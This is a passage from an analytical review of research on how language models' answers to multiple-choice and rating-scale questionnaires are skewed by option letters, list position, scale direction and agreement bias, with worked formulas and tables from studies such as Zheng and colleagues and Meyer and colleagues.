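In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) also found that models favour particular letters on knowledge tests. They tested 20 models on three sets of questions with known correct answers. Llama-30B's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose from 53.1% to 68.2% when they put every correct answer under A, and fell to 41.2% when they put them all under D. The favoured letter differed by model. On 1,000 questions with the correct answers divided equally among the letters, llama-30B chose A most often (34.6%), while gpt-3.5-turbo chose C most often (32.3%).

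Zheng and colleagues measured this bias by calculating a model's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D, then taking the standard deviation of the four figures. The result is 0 if the model does equally well whichever letter is correct. The measure requires an answer key, so researchers can't use it for personality or value items, which have no correct answer.

Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the bias came from an option's letter or its position. In one experiment they shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom. If gpt-3.5-turbo had favoured a position, each letter would have benefited about equally and the measure should have fallen sharply, but it hardly changed. In another experiment they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option in full, and most of the bias disappeared. The table gives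 the results for gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions.

| Form of the options | Bias, MMLU | Bias, ARC | Accuracy, MMLU | Accuracy, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D in order | 5.5 | 3.3 | 67.2% | 84.3% |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 3.7 | 63.9% | 80.3% |
| Letters removed | 1.0 | 0.6 | 66.7% | 84.9% |
| Lower-case letters | 6.8 | 2.1 | 67.0% | 83.1% |
| Numbers 1 to 4 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 65.8% | 82.3% |

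Zheng and colleagues conclude from this that the bias comes mainly from the label tokens and less from position. I find the shuffling result more convincing than the removal result. Removing the letters means the model neither sees a label nor answers with one, so some of the improvement could come from having it write a whole answer. Shuffling keeps the form of the reply the same, although the odd-looking lists lower the model's accuracy by about three to four points.

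Removing the letters also reduced the bias in most of the other models, though not always by much. The bias remained pronounced in llama-30B, vicuna-v1.3-33B and falcon-40B, and it rose slightly in two Llama 2 models on MMLU and ARC. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the letter and position preferences had been offsetting each other in those two models. They describe position bias as real but irregular.

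*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models writing multiple-choice questions put the correct answer first more often when the options had no labels. Writing questions is a different task from answering them, but the result is another reason not to treat an unlabelled list as neutral.

### A prior probability for each letter

The mechanism that Zheng and colleagues propose is that a model gives some label tokens more probability before the content of the options comes into play. In a simplified form of their equation,

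> P(model answers with label *i*) ∝ prior for label *i* × preference for the option that carries label *i*

The symbol ∝ means that the products still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a model prefers "Agree" to "Disagree" by 60 to 40, but has a prior of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. If "Agree" is A, the products are 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so the model answers "Agree" with a probability of 0.42/0.54, or 78%. If "Agree" is B, the products are 0.18 and 0.28, so the probability drops to 39% and "Disagree" becomes the more likely answer. If the model instead prefers "Agree" by 95 to 5, the probabilities are 98% and 89%, so "Agree" is the more likely answer with either letter.

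A prior of a given size therefore matters most when a model has only a weak preference between the options. Consistent with this, when Zheng and colleagues used an estimate of the prior to correct the answers, the ones that changed were usually those in which the model had little confidence. Preferences may be weak on many attitude items, since several answers can be defensible.

The prior in this equation includes any preference for a position as well as for a label, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, because they estimated it from lists in alphabetical order. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) estimated the same kind of prior and found that, on four-option questions, the answers that changed when options moved leaned toward letters with a higher prior. Dividing out the prior reduced this lean but barely altered the flip rate, the share of items on which the chosen content changes when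 the options are rearranged. The prior seems to explain which letters the unstable answers drift toward, but not why so many answers are unstable.

It is also unclear where the prior comes from. The frequency of English words can explain why small models favour A and I, but not why gpt-3.5-turbo favoured C. If the training text were the main cause, models trained on the same text should favour the same letters, but Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern within such model families. They suggest that the prior results from a combination of training data, model size and other training choices, which is plausible but hard to test.

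*Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* (2024) proposes a different explanation. A model may identify the right option but fail to connect it reliably with its letter, and then fall back on a letter it favours. On this account, a model with the same prior could show less bias if it were better at matching letters to options.

### What happens inside the network

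Some evidence from models' internal activity supports the idea that choosing an option and naming its letter are separate steps. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, on elementary and middle-school science questions and a simple colour-matching task. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to predict which option the model would choose. The probes could do this soon after the model had processed the last option, before it reached the word "Answer".

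At that point, the model could have stored its choice as either a letter or a position in the list. To find out which, Wong and colleagues reassigned the letters at random while keeping the options in the same order. Just after the last option, the probes could identify the chosen option's position but not its new letter. Near the point where the model answers, they could identify the letter but not the position. The model apparently chooses an option first and looks up its letter later.

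If so, position effects could arise while the model compares the options, and label effects while it converts its choice into a letter. This is an inference from the experiment. Wong and colleagues examined how models represent their answers and did not test how biased answers come about.

Shuffling the letters may also not fully separate label effects from position effects. It greatly changed how Qwen3-8B represented places in the list, while Llama-3.2-3B seemed to follow the actual order more closely. For Qwen, the letter B may partly mean "second", so a shuffled list would give it conflicting information about position.

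Researchers have also studied attention heads, which move information from one part of a text to another. Earlier work identified heads that attend to the label of the correct option and copy it into the answer. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026), the heads that determine the choice attend instead to the position where each option's text ends, which fits the two-step account. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) found that, in models that answer questions about images, the copying heads distinguish between labels more sharply in some label sets than in others, and that accuracy is higher with the sets they distinguish well. Labels can therefore affect an answer even if the model favours none of them.

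### Whether newer models follow the label or the place

The studies that found stronger label effects than position effects mostly used models from 2023 or earlier. A more recent study, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026), suggests the opposite. Ovcharov showed models only the four answer options for questions from Ukraine's examination for judges, to measure how often they could guess the correct answer. This also reveals any bias towards particular labels or positions, since a model has less content to guide its choice.

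On 400 of these items, he labelled the options with Latin letters, Cyrillic letters or digits. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided the first option because of the token "A", the avoidance should have changed with the labels. The table shows how often the models chose the first or last option, where an even spread would give 25%.

| Labels | Sonnet 4.6, first option | Sonnet 4.6, last option | Nova Pro, first option |
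|---|---|---|---|
| Latin letters | 9.2% | 41.5% | 18.0% |
| Cyrillic letters | 9.8% | 47.7% | 14.7% |
| Digits | 9.0% | 31.0% | 18.2% |

Sonnet's avoidance of the first option stayed almost the same, and Nova Pro's changed only slightly, but Sonnet's preference for the last option depended on the labels. Ovcharov concludes that the bias is mainly about position and secondarily about tokens.

That conclusion goes a little beyond what the test shows. Each set of labels was in its normal order, so the first option was always A, its Cyrillic counterpart or 1. A model that avoids whichever label normally begins a sequence would therefore give the same answers as one that avoids the first position. Shuffling the labels, as Zheng and colleagues did, would distinguish the two. The results are still strong evidence that a bias against one particular token doesn't explain the avoidance of the first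 option, at least in Sonnet.

The secondary effect is also large. Sonnet chose the last option 16.7 points more often with Cyrillic letters than with digits. Its accuracy barely changed across the three label sets, because the correct answers were spread over all four positions and gains in one position offset losses in another. On an attitude scale, the last option is usually the same end of the scale on every item, so a shift of that size would directly change the score.

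Which of the two biases is stronger probably differs by model as well as by generation. *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* (2024) had models judge which of two answers was better. It found that position bias was stronger in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which favoured later options, while symbol bias was stronger in GPT-4o.

*GYROval* presents it as an open dispute whether models favour particular tokens or particular positions, and cites Zheng and colleagues and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues in support of tokens. It describes the latter's finding as an A-bias in 43 models that persists when the options are in random order. However, A was still the first label in every list, so that result can't separate a preference for the letter from a preference for the first position. Only their appendix on five families of base models separates the two. In discussing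 remedies, *GYROval* calls the bias token-level, which Ovcharov's results make doubtful for at least one recent model.

*GYROval* gives models short scenarios with two courses of action, "Option 1" and "Option 2", and counts how often they choose the one that stands for a particular value, such as personal autonomy. The main run kept the options in a fixed order, and the counted answer was Option 2 in 129 of the 141 items that an automated check could classify. If a model chose Option 2 five percentage points too often, whatever the cause, its score on those items would rise by about four points (5 × (129 − 12)/141). Models with different biases towards either option would have their scores shifted by different amounts, which would look like differences in values. A pilot study found no substantial order effects, but its surviving records don't give the number of items, the models or the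 size of the effects, so we can't tell how large a shift it could have missed.

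## Scale direction: running from agree to disagree or from disagree to agree

The options on a rating scale run in order from one end of an attitude to the other, so a model that tends to choose the last option or high numbers will have its score shifted towards the same end on every item with the same layout. Researchers check for this by reversing the scale, which can mean listing the options in the opposite order, changing which numbers mean agreement, or doing both.

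### Four layouts of the same scale

In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, nine statements about moral questions such as whether failing to help someone is as wrong as harming them. The models rated their agreement on a seven-point scale, and the researchers wrote six versions of the instructions. Four versions number the options, and together they cover every combination of listing order and whether higher numbers mean more agreement or more disagreement. The table shows the first and last option in each list.

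| | 7 means "Strongly agree" | 1 means "Strongly agree" |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement comes first | 1 = Strongly disagree … 7 = Strongly agree | 7 = Strongly disagree … 1 = Strongly agree |
| Agreement comes first | 7 = Strongly agree … 1 = Strongly disagree | 1 = Strongly agree … 7 = Strongly disagree |

The other two versions list the seven answers in words only, once in each direction.

To compare the layouts, a researcher first converts every reply so that 7 means strong agreement. The researcher then interprets any difference in the replies according to what changed between the layouts.

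| What the researcher changes | Move in the table above | What happens to "Strongly agree" | Preference the comparison can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing order only | Down a column | Moves from last place to first, keeps its number | Early or late places |
| Number meaning only | Along a row | Keeps its place, changes from 7 to 1 | High or low numbers |
| Both | From the top left to the bottom right | Moves from last place to first, changes from 7 to 1 | Late places and high numbers combined, or early places and low numbers combined |

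Changing an answer's position and number together makes their effects hard to separate, as does reversing a list while the letters stay in alphabetical order. If a model tends to choose later positions and higher numbers, the two effects add up. If it tends to choose later positions and lower numbers, they can cancel.

None of these comparisons can detect agreement bias. A model that tends to agree will do so regardless of where "agree" appears in the list or which number it has, so detecting this bias requires reverse-worded items.

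The six prompts could separate a preference for certain positions in the list from a preference for certain numbers, but Marraffini and colleagues published only averages over all six. To test whether the prompts mattered, they gave GPT-3.5 one statement ten times with each prompt. The answers differed between prompts by more than chance would explain (p = 0.022), but the test doesn't show whether the direction of the scale or some other feature of the prompts was responsible. The reported statistic gives p = 0.022 if seven prompts were compared, and about 0.012 if there were six. The seventh may have been the scale's original instructions, which explain only the numbers 1, 4 and 7.

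### What happened when researchers reversed a scale

In *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), Schelb, Garcia and colleagues reversed the Beck Depression Inventory, which asks people to choose one of four statements for each of 21 symptoms. In the normal version, the statements about sadness run from 0 ("I do not feel sad") to 3 ("I am so sad and unhappy that I can't stand it"). In the reversed version, the most severe statement comes first and is numbered 0, so both its position and its number change. They then subtracted each reversed answer from 3, so that a high score meant depression in both versions.

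GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B answered each version as 250 invented people, each described in the prompt only by a title and a surname. In the normal version, Qwen's score was in the normal range, GPT-4o mini's indicated a mild mood disturbance, and Llama's indicated moderate depression. Reversing the scale significantly lowered GPT-4o mini's and Llama's scores, enough to change their severity categories, and slightly raised Qwen's.

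GPT-4o mini and Llama therefore chose severe statements less often when those statements came first and had low numbers. They may favour later positions, higher numbers or both. Using only the normal version would have made both models look more depressed than using only the reversed version.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* found that flipping the scale shifted the answers of Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, by about 0.20 on a 0-to-1 range. The study suggests that the model's small size may partly explain the large effect. When the prompt contained a persona, flipping the scale changed the average answer by 0.17 to 0.23, depending on the demographic group. When the model was trained further to imitate a group, the change ranged from 0.13 to 0.30.

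These uneven shifts changed how the groups compared. In the original direction, the version trained to imitate women averaged 0.54 and the version trained to imitate liberals averaged 0.46. With the scale flipped, they averaged 0.26 and 0.32, which reversed their order. These averages cover items on many unrelated subjects, so they don't measure a single attitude, but the same reversal could happen on a real attitude scale.

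*Beyond Marginal Distributions* interprets the shift as a preference for later options, but it could also be a preference for high numbers. The researchers converted the flipped answers back to the original scale, which suggests that the numbers had stayed in place while the wording moved. If each number had moved with its option, they would not have needed to convert the answers.

The instructions may also have contributed. They show a sample question where 1 means "Agree strongly" and 4 means "Strongly disagree", but then give "4: Agree strongly" as a sample answer. A small model might copy the 4, which on a four-point scale would look like a preference for the last option.

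*Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a position survives when one model call writes an argument for it and a second call reads the argument and identifies the position. Both calls used the same five options, from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly", labelled with letters instead of numbers. Scale direction seemed to make little difference overall. Over 112 debate propositions, GPT-4o-mini recovered the original position in 57.0% of cases with agreement first and 58.4% with disagreement first.

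The average changes only slightly because larger changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. The table also includes a run in which the second call was made five times for each argument, with the options in a random order each time.

| Original position | Agreement first | Disagreement first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 93.3% | 83.0% | 90.3% |
| Agree | 10.8% | 5.3% | 19.6% |
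| Neutral | 71.7% | 71.7% | 71.3% |
| Disagree | 31.0% | 41.1% | 35.5% |
| Disagree strongly | 78.4% | 90.7% | 68.0% |
| Average | 57.0% | 58.4% | 56.9% |

GPT-4o-mini recovered both strong positions more often when they came first than when they came last, by 10.3 points for "Agree strongly" and 12.3 points for "Disagree strongly". It also recovered the two milder positions more often in second place than in fourth. Reversing the list raised recovery on one side of the scale and lowered it on the other, so the average barely changed. These order effects appeared even though the prompt included an instruction not to let the order of the options influence the decision.

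The result reveals little about GPT-4o-mini's own attitudes, because the task was to recognise a position in a text. But it shows that a stable average is poor evidence that direction has no effect. If a model gives more agreeing answers, or reads more answers as agreement, when agreement comes first and fewer when it comes last, the changes on the two sides would move an attitude score in the same direction instead of cancelling.

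GPT-4o mini also seems to have leaned in opposite directions in these two studies. On the depression inventory, it favoured statements that came late and had high numbers, but in the argument task it did better with options that came early and had early letters. It might favour high numbers in one task and early positions in the other, or its preferred position might depend on the task, as gpt-5-mini's did. Both experiments changed position and label together, so they can't show which explanation is right.

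### Why an ordered scale differs from other lists

The options on a seven-point agreement scale can be arranged in 5,040 orders, but only two run steadily from one end to the other. Any other order looks like a mistake, and a model may use such a list differently from a normal scale. With a list of seven countries, most orders look equally reasonable.

Whether the scale runs from agree to disagree or from disagree to agree, the strongest answers are at the ends of the list. If a model favours the first and last options over those in between, it will give strong answers in both directions that look like firm opinions, and reversing the scale won't reveal the problem.

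The random-order run in *Stance Drift* gives some reason to doubt that the two directions together represent all possible orders. If they did, the random-order results should be close to the average of the two directions. For "Disagree strongly", that average is about 85%, but the random-order result was 68%. For "Agree", the average is about 8%, compared with 20% in random order. Both differences fit a model that favours the ends of the list. The result for "Agree strongly" doesn't fit, because it was slightly higher in random order than the average. The comparison is also rough, because Liu and colleagues randomized the options only for the second call, whereas the reversed run may have changed both calls.

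Some published scales give agreement the high numbers and others give it the low ones, but the numbers usually rise down the page in both, so both layouts look familiar. The Greatest Good Benchmark uses these two layouts and two less common ones that count down from 7 to 1. Switching between the familiar layouts changes both the position of the agree options and their numbers, so a researcher who wants to isolate either effect has to use a less familiar list that counts down.

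Many researchers choose the natural layouts, keeping the numbers in order and reversing the wording, as Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) did in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*. They asked eleven models to rate short descriptions of people and situations, for instance on how fair a worker's wage is. The descriptions varied in details such as the worker's gender, nationality and experience, and each model rated each description 400 times.

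Their design partly protects against a directional preference because it compares ratings of different descriptions on the same scale. If a model favours high numbers by half a point, the ratings of a man's wage and a woman's wage both rise by about half a point, and the difference between them stays the same. The protection weakens near the ends of the scale because ratings cannot go past the endpoints.

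Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, turned questions about gender into statements and asked three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters how far they agreed. They used scales of 2, 4, 5, 9 and 10 points, each in both directions. One example scale runs from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and another from 1 (strongly agree) to 4.

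Such prompts name only the two ends of the scale, so they have no full list in which an option can come early or late. A difference between the two directions would therefore come mainly from the numbers, although the order of the ends in the sentence might also matter. The model also has to work out what the numbers in between mean, which leaves more room for misunderstanding.

### Telling a misread scale from a preference

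A model may misread the scale and answer 7 for strong agreement when 7 is labelled strong disagreement. The researcher then converts the 7 to a 1, and the answer is wrongly counted as strong disagreement.

Misreading and preference have different effects on the scores. Suppose an item has an average score of *x* on a scale from 1 to *k* in a familiar layout, and the model misreads a share *m* of its replies in an unfamiliar one. The expected score in the unfamiliar layout is

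> (1 − *m*) × *x* + *m* × (*k* + 1 − *x*)

The second part is the score reflected around the midpoint. A preference for high or low numbers would instead raise or lower every item's score by roughly the same amount. The table shows both for three invented items on a five-point scale.

| Item | Familiar layout | 25% of replies misread | Preference that lowers agreement by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model mostly agrees | 4.6 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
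| Model is neutral | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Model mostly disagrees | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

Misreading lowers high scores and raises low ones, while a preference moves all scores in the same direction. Misreading can leave the questionnaire's average unchanged, as it does here, so researchers need to compare the layouts item by item.

A model that is less sure of its answers in an unfamiliar layout will also have average scores closer to the midpoint. The individual replies can help distinguish this uncertainty from misreading the scale. If the model usually answers 5 and sometimes misreads the scale, its converted replies will be mostly 5s with some 1s and few answers in between. If it has become unsure, more of its replies should be 2s, 3s and 4s.

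This reasoning helps with the two reversals that used numbers. Misreading can't easily explain the drop in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*. With personas, the average was about 0.47 in the original direction, so a model that misread every flipped scale would have averaged about 0.53, but the actual average was about 0.26. Misreading could have lowered the average only if it was much more common on items with high scores.

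Misreading is also a poor explanation for the lower depression scores of GPT-4o mini and Llama. The inventory's maximum is 63, and a score in the usual range for moderate depression is less than half of that, so misreading some of the answers would have raised the scores of all three models. It could explain Qwen's slight rise, because even a few misread answers can raise a low score. If a model's true score were 6, misreading 3% of its answers would raise it to about 7.5. The Beck inventory is also widely known, so a model might have learned that 0 goes with "I do not feel sad" and answer 0 even when the list pairs that statement with a different number.

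A more direct check is to ask for both the number and the wording. In the reversed inventory, the reply "0. I do not feel sad" has the number of the most severe statement and the wording of the mildest. Schelb and colleagues score replies with a program that looks for an option's number and its wording separately, and marks a tie between two options as inconclusive. Discarding such replies keeps wrong scores out of the data, but it also removes evidence of misreading. Counting them in each layout would be more useful. If they are common only when the numbering is unusual, the model is probably misreading the numbering.

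Researchers can also include statements with an obvious answer, such as "Paris is in France". A model that strongly disagrees with such a statement in one layout but not in another has almost certainly misread the scale. Comparing an attitude rating with a written answer to a different question is a less reliable way to detect this. In an example from Merzlyakova and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B answered "The boy" when asked who was bad at maths, but strongly disagreed that the boy was bad at maths. The scale ran in the usual direction, so the contradiction probably came from the change of question and answer format.

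In studies that compare descriptions, a preference for high numbers mostly cancels out when researchers subtract one rating from another, but misreading the scale can shrink the difference. Suppose a model rates two descriptions half a point apart but misreads the reversed scale in 20% of its replies. The difference on that scale shrinks to 0.3 and the average across both directions to 0.4, so the model would seem less biased than it is. Weeber and colleagues used both directions, so their data would allow a comparison.

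The error can also occur after the model has answered. Marraffini and colleagues had the models write out their reasoning before giving a rating, then used GPT-3.5 to convert each reply into a number. If GPT-3.5 treated 7 as agreement when the prompt had defined it as disagreement, a correct answer would have received the wrong score.

Marraffini and colleagues discarded 5 of their 30 measurements because the answers varied so much that they saw no consistent moral preference. One was Falcon-40B's score on the four statements about harming some people to help others, which had a standard deviation of 2.57. Choosing all seven answers equally often would give a standard deviation of 2, so Falcon's answers must have been concentrated towards the two ends of the scale.

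A model with a consistent view could produce this pattern by misreading the scale. If it always strongly disagreed but misread the two prompts in which 1 means agreement, it would score 1 on four of the six prompts and 7 on the other two, for a standard deviation of 2.8. A model that always chose the last option would have a standard deviation of 3, and a model with strong but different views on the four statements could also have a high standard deviation. Separate scores for each prompt would distinguish these cases. Misreading would reverse the answers only where 1 means agreement, while a preference for the last option would reverse them whenever the listing order changed. Different views on the four statements would stay the same across all six prompts.

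## Agreement bias and reverse-worded items

To detect agreement bias, or acquiescence, researchers need statements with opposite meanings, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". A model that agrees with both is responding to something other than their content.

A model that gives high answers to both a statement and its reverse may not have a tendency to agree. Suppose every item lists five options from "1. Strongly disagree" at the top to "5. Strongly agree" at the bottom. A model that tends to agree will give high answers to both statements, but so will one that tends to choose the last option or high numbers. If the options had letters, a preference for E would have the same effect. These tendencies produce the same replies as long as the layout stays fixed, so no analysis of the replies can tell them apart.

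Meyer and colleagues therefore measure a broader quantity, directional response bias (*b*), which covers any tendency to answer toward one end of the scale regardless of content. They also measure it in tasks with no statements to agree with. In their lottery problems, a model chooses between a safe gamble and a risky one, with the risky one sometimes labelled A and sometimes B. A model that always answers B has a large *b* because of the label or the position, not agreement.

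### Separating trait from bias

For one respondent and one item, Meyer and colleagues write the answer as

> *x* = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + *ε*

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a 1-to-5 scale), and *θ* is the trait, in points on the same scale. The keying *k* is +1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed items, and *ε* is noise. A high *θ* raises answers to forward-keyed items and lowers answers to reverse-keyed ones, while a positive *b* raises both.

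Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. If *F* is the mean answer to the forward-keyed items and *R* is the mean answer to the reverse-keyed items before recoding, then

> *F* = *θ* + *b*
>
> *R* = 2*m* − *θ* + *b*

Subtracting *R* from *F* removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait. Rearranging gives an estimate of each:

> *θ* = *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2
>
> *b* = (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*

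If a model's answers average 3.8 on the forward-keyed neuroticism items and 2.8 on the reverse-keyed ones, half the difference is 0.5. Adding that to the scale midpoint of 3 gives a trait estimate of 3.5. Half the sum is 3.3, which is 0.3 above the midpoint, so *b* is 0.3. The answers describe a slightly anxious respondent and show a bias of 0.3 points toward agreement.

### How much of the bias reaches the score

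Most studies report a single recoded score instead of separate estimates of trait and bias. Recoding replaces *R* with 2*m* − *R*, which equals *θ* − *b*, so the bias now lowers the reverse-keyed part of the score. If *p* is the share of items that are reverse-keyed, the score is

> (1 − *p*)(*θ* + *b*) + *p*(*θ* − *b*) = *θ* + (1 − 2*p*)*b*

The bias shifts the score by its full amount when no items are reverse-keyed, cancels out when half are, and shifts the score by the same amount in the opposite direction when all are. The table applies the formula to the model above and to one that answers 4 to every item.

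| Model | Trait | *b* | Score on forward-keyed items only | Score on the neuroticism scale (*p* = 0.45) | Score on reverse-keyed items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example model | 3.5 | 0.3 | 3.80 | 3.53 | 3.20 |
| Always answers 4 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.00 | 3.10 | 2.00 |

The second model looks anxious on one set of items and calm on the other, although its answer never changes. Five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested also gave the same number to every item of the personality inventory. Four of them have between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and the fifth, TildeOpen-30b, has 30 billion.

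Scales that researchers use side by side can differ greatly in *p*. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, had models answer four workplace scales as if they were particular Lithuanian employees. The work performance and work engagement scales have no reverse-keyed items, the scale for attitudes to change has 5 out of 18, and the scale for engagement with change has 8 out of 15. By the formula, the first two scores include all of *b*, the attitude score includes 44% of it, and *b* almost cancels out in the last. A model with a positive *b* would seem more engaged with its work than with change, even if its answers had nothing to do with either. Researchers also have to recode reverse-keyed items on both sides of a comparison. An earlier version of this audit compared unreversed model answers with reversed human ones, and correcting the error changed the ranking of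 the models.

### What 56 models' answers showed

Meyer and colleagues gave the IPIP-NEO-300 to 46 open-weight and 10 proprietary models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. For each trait, every respondent has one value of *F* and one of *R*, and *ρ* is the correlation between the two across respondents. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high *F* will have a low *R*, and *ρ* will be negative. If they differ mainly in agreement bias, those with a high *F* will also have a high *R*, and *ρ* will be positive.

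The equations turn this into a number. The covariance of *F* and *R* is the variance of *b* minus the variance of *θ*. If trait and bias are independent, *F* and *R* each have a variance equal to the sum of the two. Ignoring noise,

> *ρ* = (σ<sub>b</sub>² − σ<sub>θ</sub>²)/(σ<sub>b</sub>² + σ<sub>θ</sub>²)

and the share of the variance that comes from bias is

> σ<sub>b</sub>²/(σ<sub>b</sub>² + σ<sub>θ</sub>²) = (1 + *ρ*)/2

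The table gives the correlations. A correlation of −1 means respondents differ only in the trait, +1 means they differ only in bias, and 0 means the trait and bias contribute equally to their differences.

| Trait | People | All 56 models | Without the 5 constant responders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 | +0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 | +0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 | +0.74 |
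| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 | +0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 | +0.59 |

Bias therefore accounts for 81–90% of the variance between models, compared with 9–16% between people. Excluding the constant responders lowers the range for models to about 78–87%.

These percentages describe differences in how models answer the items, not differences in their final scores. The bias share for neuroticism is 84%, but with *p* = 0.45, the score contains only a tenth of *b* and so a hundredth of its variance. By the formula, bias then accounts for about 5% of the systematic variance in neuroticism scores. It would account for the full 84% if every item were forward-keyed. The result is a much stronger objection to profiles from one-directional questionnaires than to profiles from this nearly balanced inventory.

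Once the bias cancels in a balanced questionnaire, little consistency remains between its items. Researchers usually take correlations between recoded items as a sign that a scale measures something coherent. In the model above, the covariance of two recoded items is the variance of *θ* plus that of *b* if they have the same keying, and the variance of *θ* minus that of *b* if they have opposite keying. A one-directional scale contains only pairs with the same keying, so a constant lean toward one end makes it look reliable.

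Meyer and colleagues tested this on 29 instruments, the five personality scales and 24 questionnaires and tasks about risk. Across the instruments, the correlation between *p* and the average correlation among a scale's items was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers to different items correlated at 0.61 on average. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of reliability, was between 0.85 and 0.96, which researchers would normally call good or excellent. On balanced scales, the average correlation was near zero, and alpha fell as low as −0.52 on one behavioural task. Alpha can turn negative because a balanced scale has slightly more pairs of items with opposite keying than with the same keying.

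Decisions from Description, which asks for choices between gambles with stated odds, is weaker evidence than the other behavioural tasks because the position of the risky option depended on whether the gamble involved gains or losses. A model that avoids risk with gains but takes risks to avoid losses would appear to prefer a position.

### The ten prompting conditions

Meyer and colleagues checked whether the result depended on the prompt by varying whether the model saw earlier items, whether they used its written answer or its token probabilities, and whether the options were in standard or flipped order. In other conditions, they gave the model real people's earlier answers and read its probabilities for the next item. The correlation between *p* and consistency was between −0.83 and −0.95 in all ten conditions. They ran these checks only on the open-weight models.

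The correlation on flipped scales shows that bias dominates in both layouts, but not that it is the same bias. Let *a* be the part of *b* due to agreement and *s* the part due to the layout, such as a preference for the last option or for high numbers. Then *b* = *a* + *s* in the standard layout and, once the answers are converted back, *b* = *a* − *s* when the layout is fully reversed. If every model had only a layout preference, flipping the scale would change the sign of each model's *b*, but the models would differ from one another as much as before, and *p* would predict consistency just as well. Comparing each model's *b* in the two layouts would identify the cause, since half the sum is *a* and half the difference is *s*.

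### Larger and proprietary models

Among the 46 open-weight models, which range from 1 to 70 billion parameters, bias declined only weakly with size. The correlation between the absolute value of *b* and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −0.14 and −0.25, depending on the trait, and was not significant for any trait. With 46 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.29 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level, so a modest decline could easily go undetected.

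The ten proprietary models, including three Claude models and three GPT-5.4 models, were less biased than the open-weight models, significantly so for agreeableness and neuroticism. Across the scales and tasks with reverse-keyed items, the average absolute bias was 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open-weight models. For both groups combined, bias was higher on the risk instruments (0.51) than on the personality scales (0.30). Meyer and colleagues suggest that training data may contain more material about personality tests.

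On conscientiousness and agreeableness, the proprietary models' agreement bias matched that of the median person. It was about twice the human median on openness and extraversion, and in between on neuroticism. Meyer and colleagues' conclusion that even the most capable models remain outside the human range is therefore too strong. The models look worse when compared with the average human profile, which has a bias of only 0.09. Meyer and colleagues prefer this comparison because averaging over people removes noise, but it also cancels real biases, since people who lean toward agreement offset people who lean the other way.

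### Objections to the 81–90% figure

Bias can account for a large share of the variance either because the bias is large or because models barely differ in the trait. Suppose the bias, *b*, has a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If the trait has a standard deviation of 0.6, bias accounts for 20% of the variance. If the trait's standard deviation is only 0.13, the same bias accounts for 84%. Developers who all train their models to be helpful and even-tempered could produce the second situation.

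Meyer and colleagues argue that a pull toward socially desirable answers would appear as trait variance, but this holds only if training creates a stronger pull in some models than in others. An equal pull would shift the average trait scores and leave the variance small. Their data are partial evidence against an equal pull, because the models' trait estimates cluster near the midpoint on every trait, whereas a shared desirable profile should be high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism. The open-weight models' agreement bias is also large in absolute terms. Small trait differences could matter more for the proprietary models, whose bias is closer to that of people.

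The formula for the share assumes that trait and bias are independent. If they aren't, the covariance of *F* and *R* stays the same because the extra terms cancel, so the sign of *ρ* still shows whether trait or bias has the larger variance. But the variances of *F* and *R* become unequal, which pushes the estimated share further from 50%. If the true share were 75%, a correlation of 0.5 between trait and bias would raise the estimate to about 78%, and a correlation of 0.8 would raise it to about 85%. Dependence could therefore inflate the estimate somewhat, but it can't explain why *ρ* has opposite signs for models and people.

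**Trouble with reversed statements.** A model might answer forward-keyed items correctly but treat some reverse-keyed ones as if they were forward-keyed. If it does this on a share *w* of the reverse-keyed items, the equations give

> estimated *b* = *w*(*θ* − *m*)

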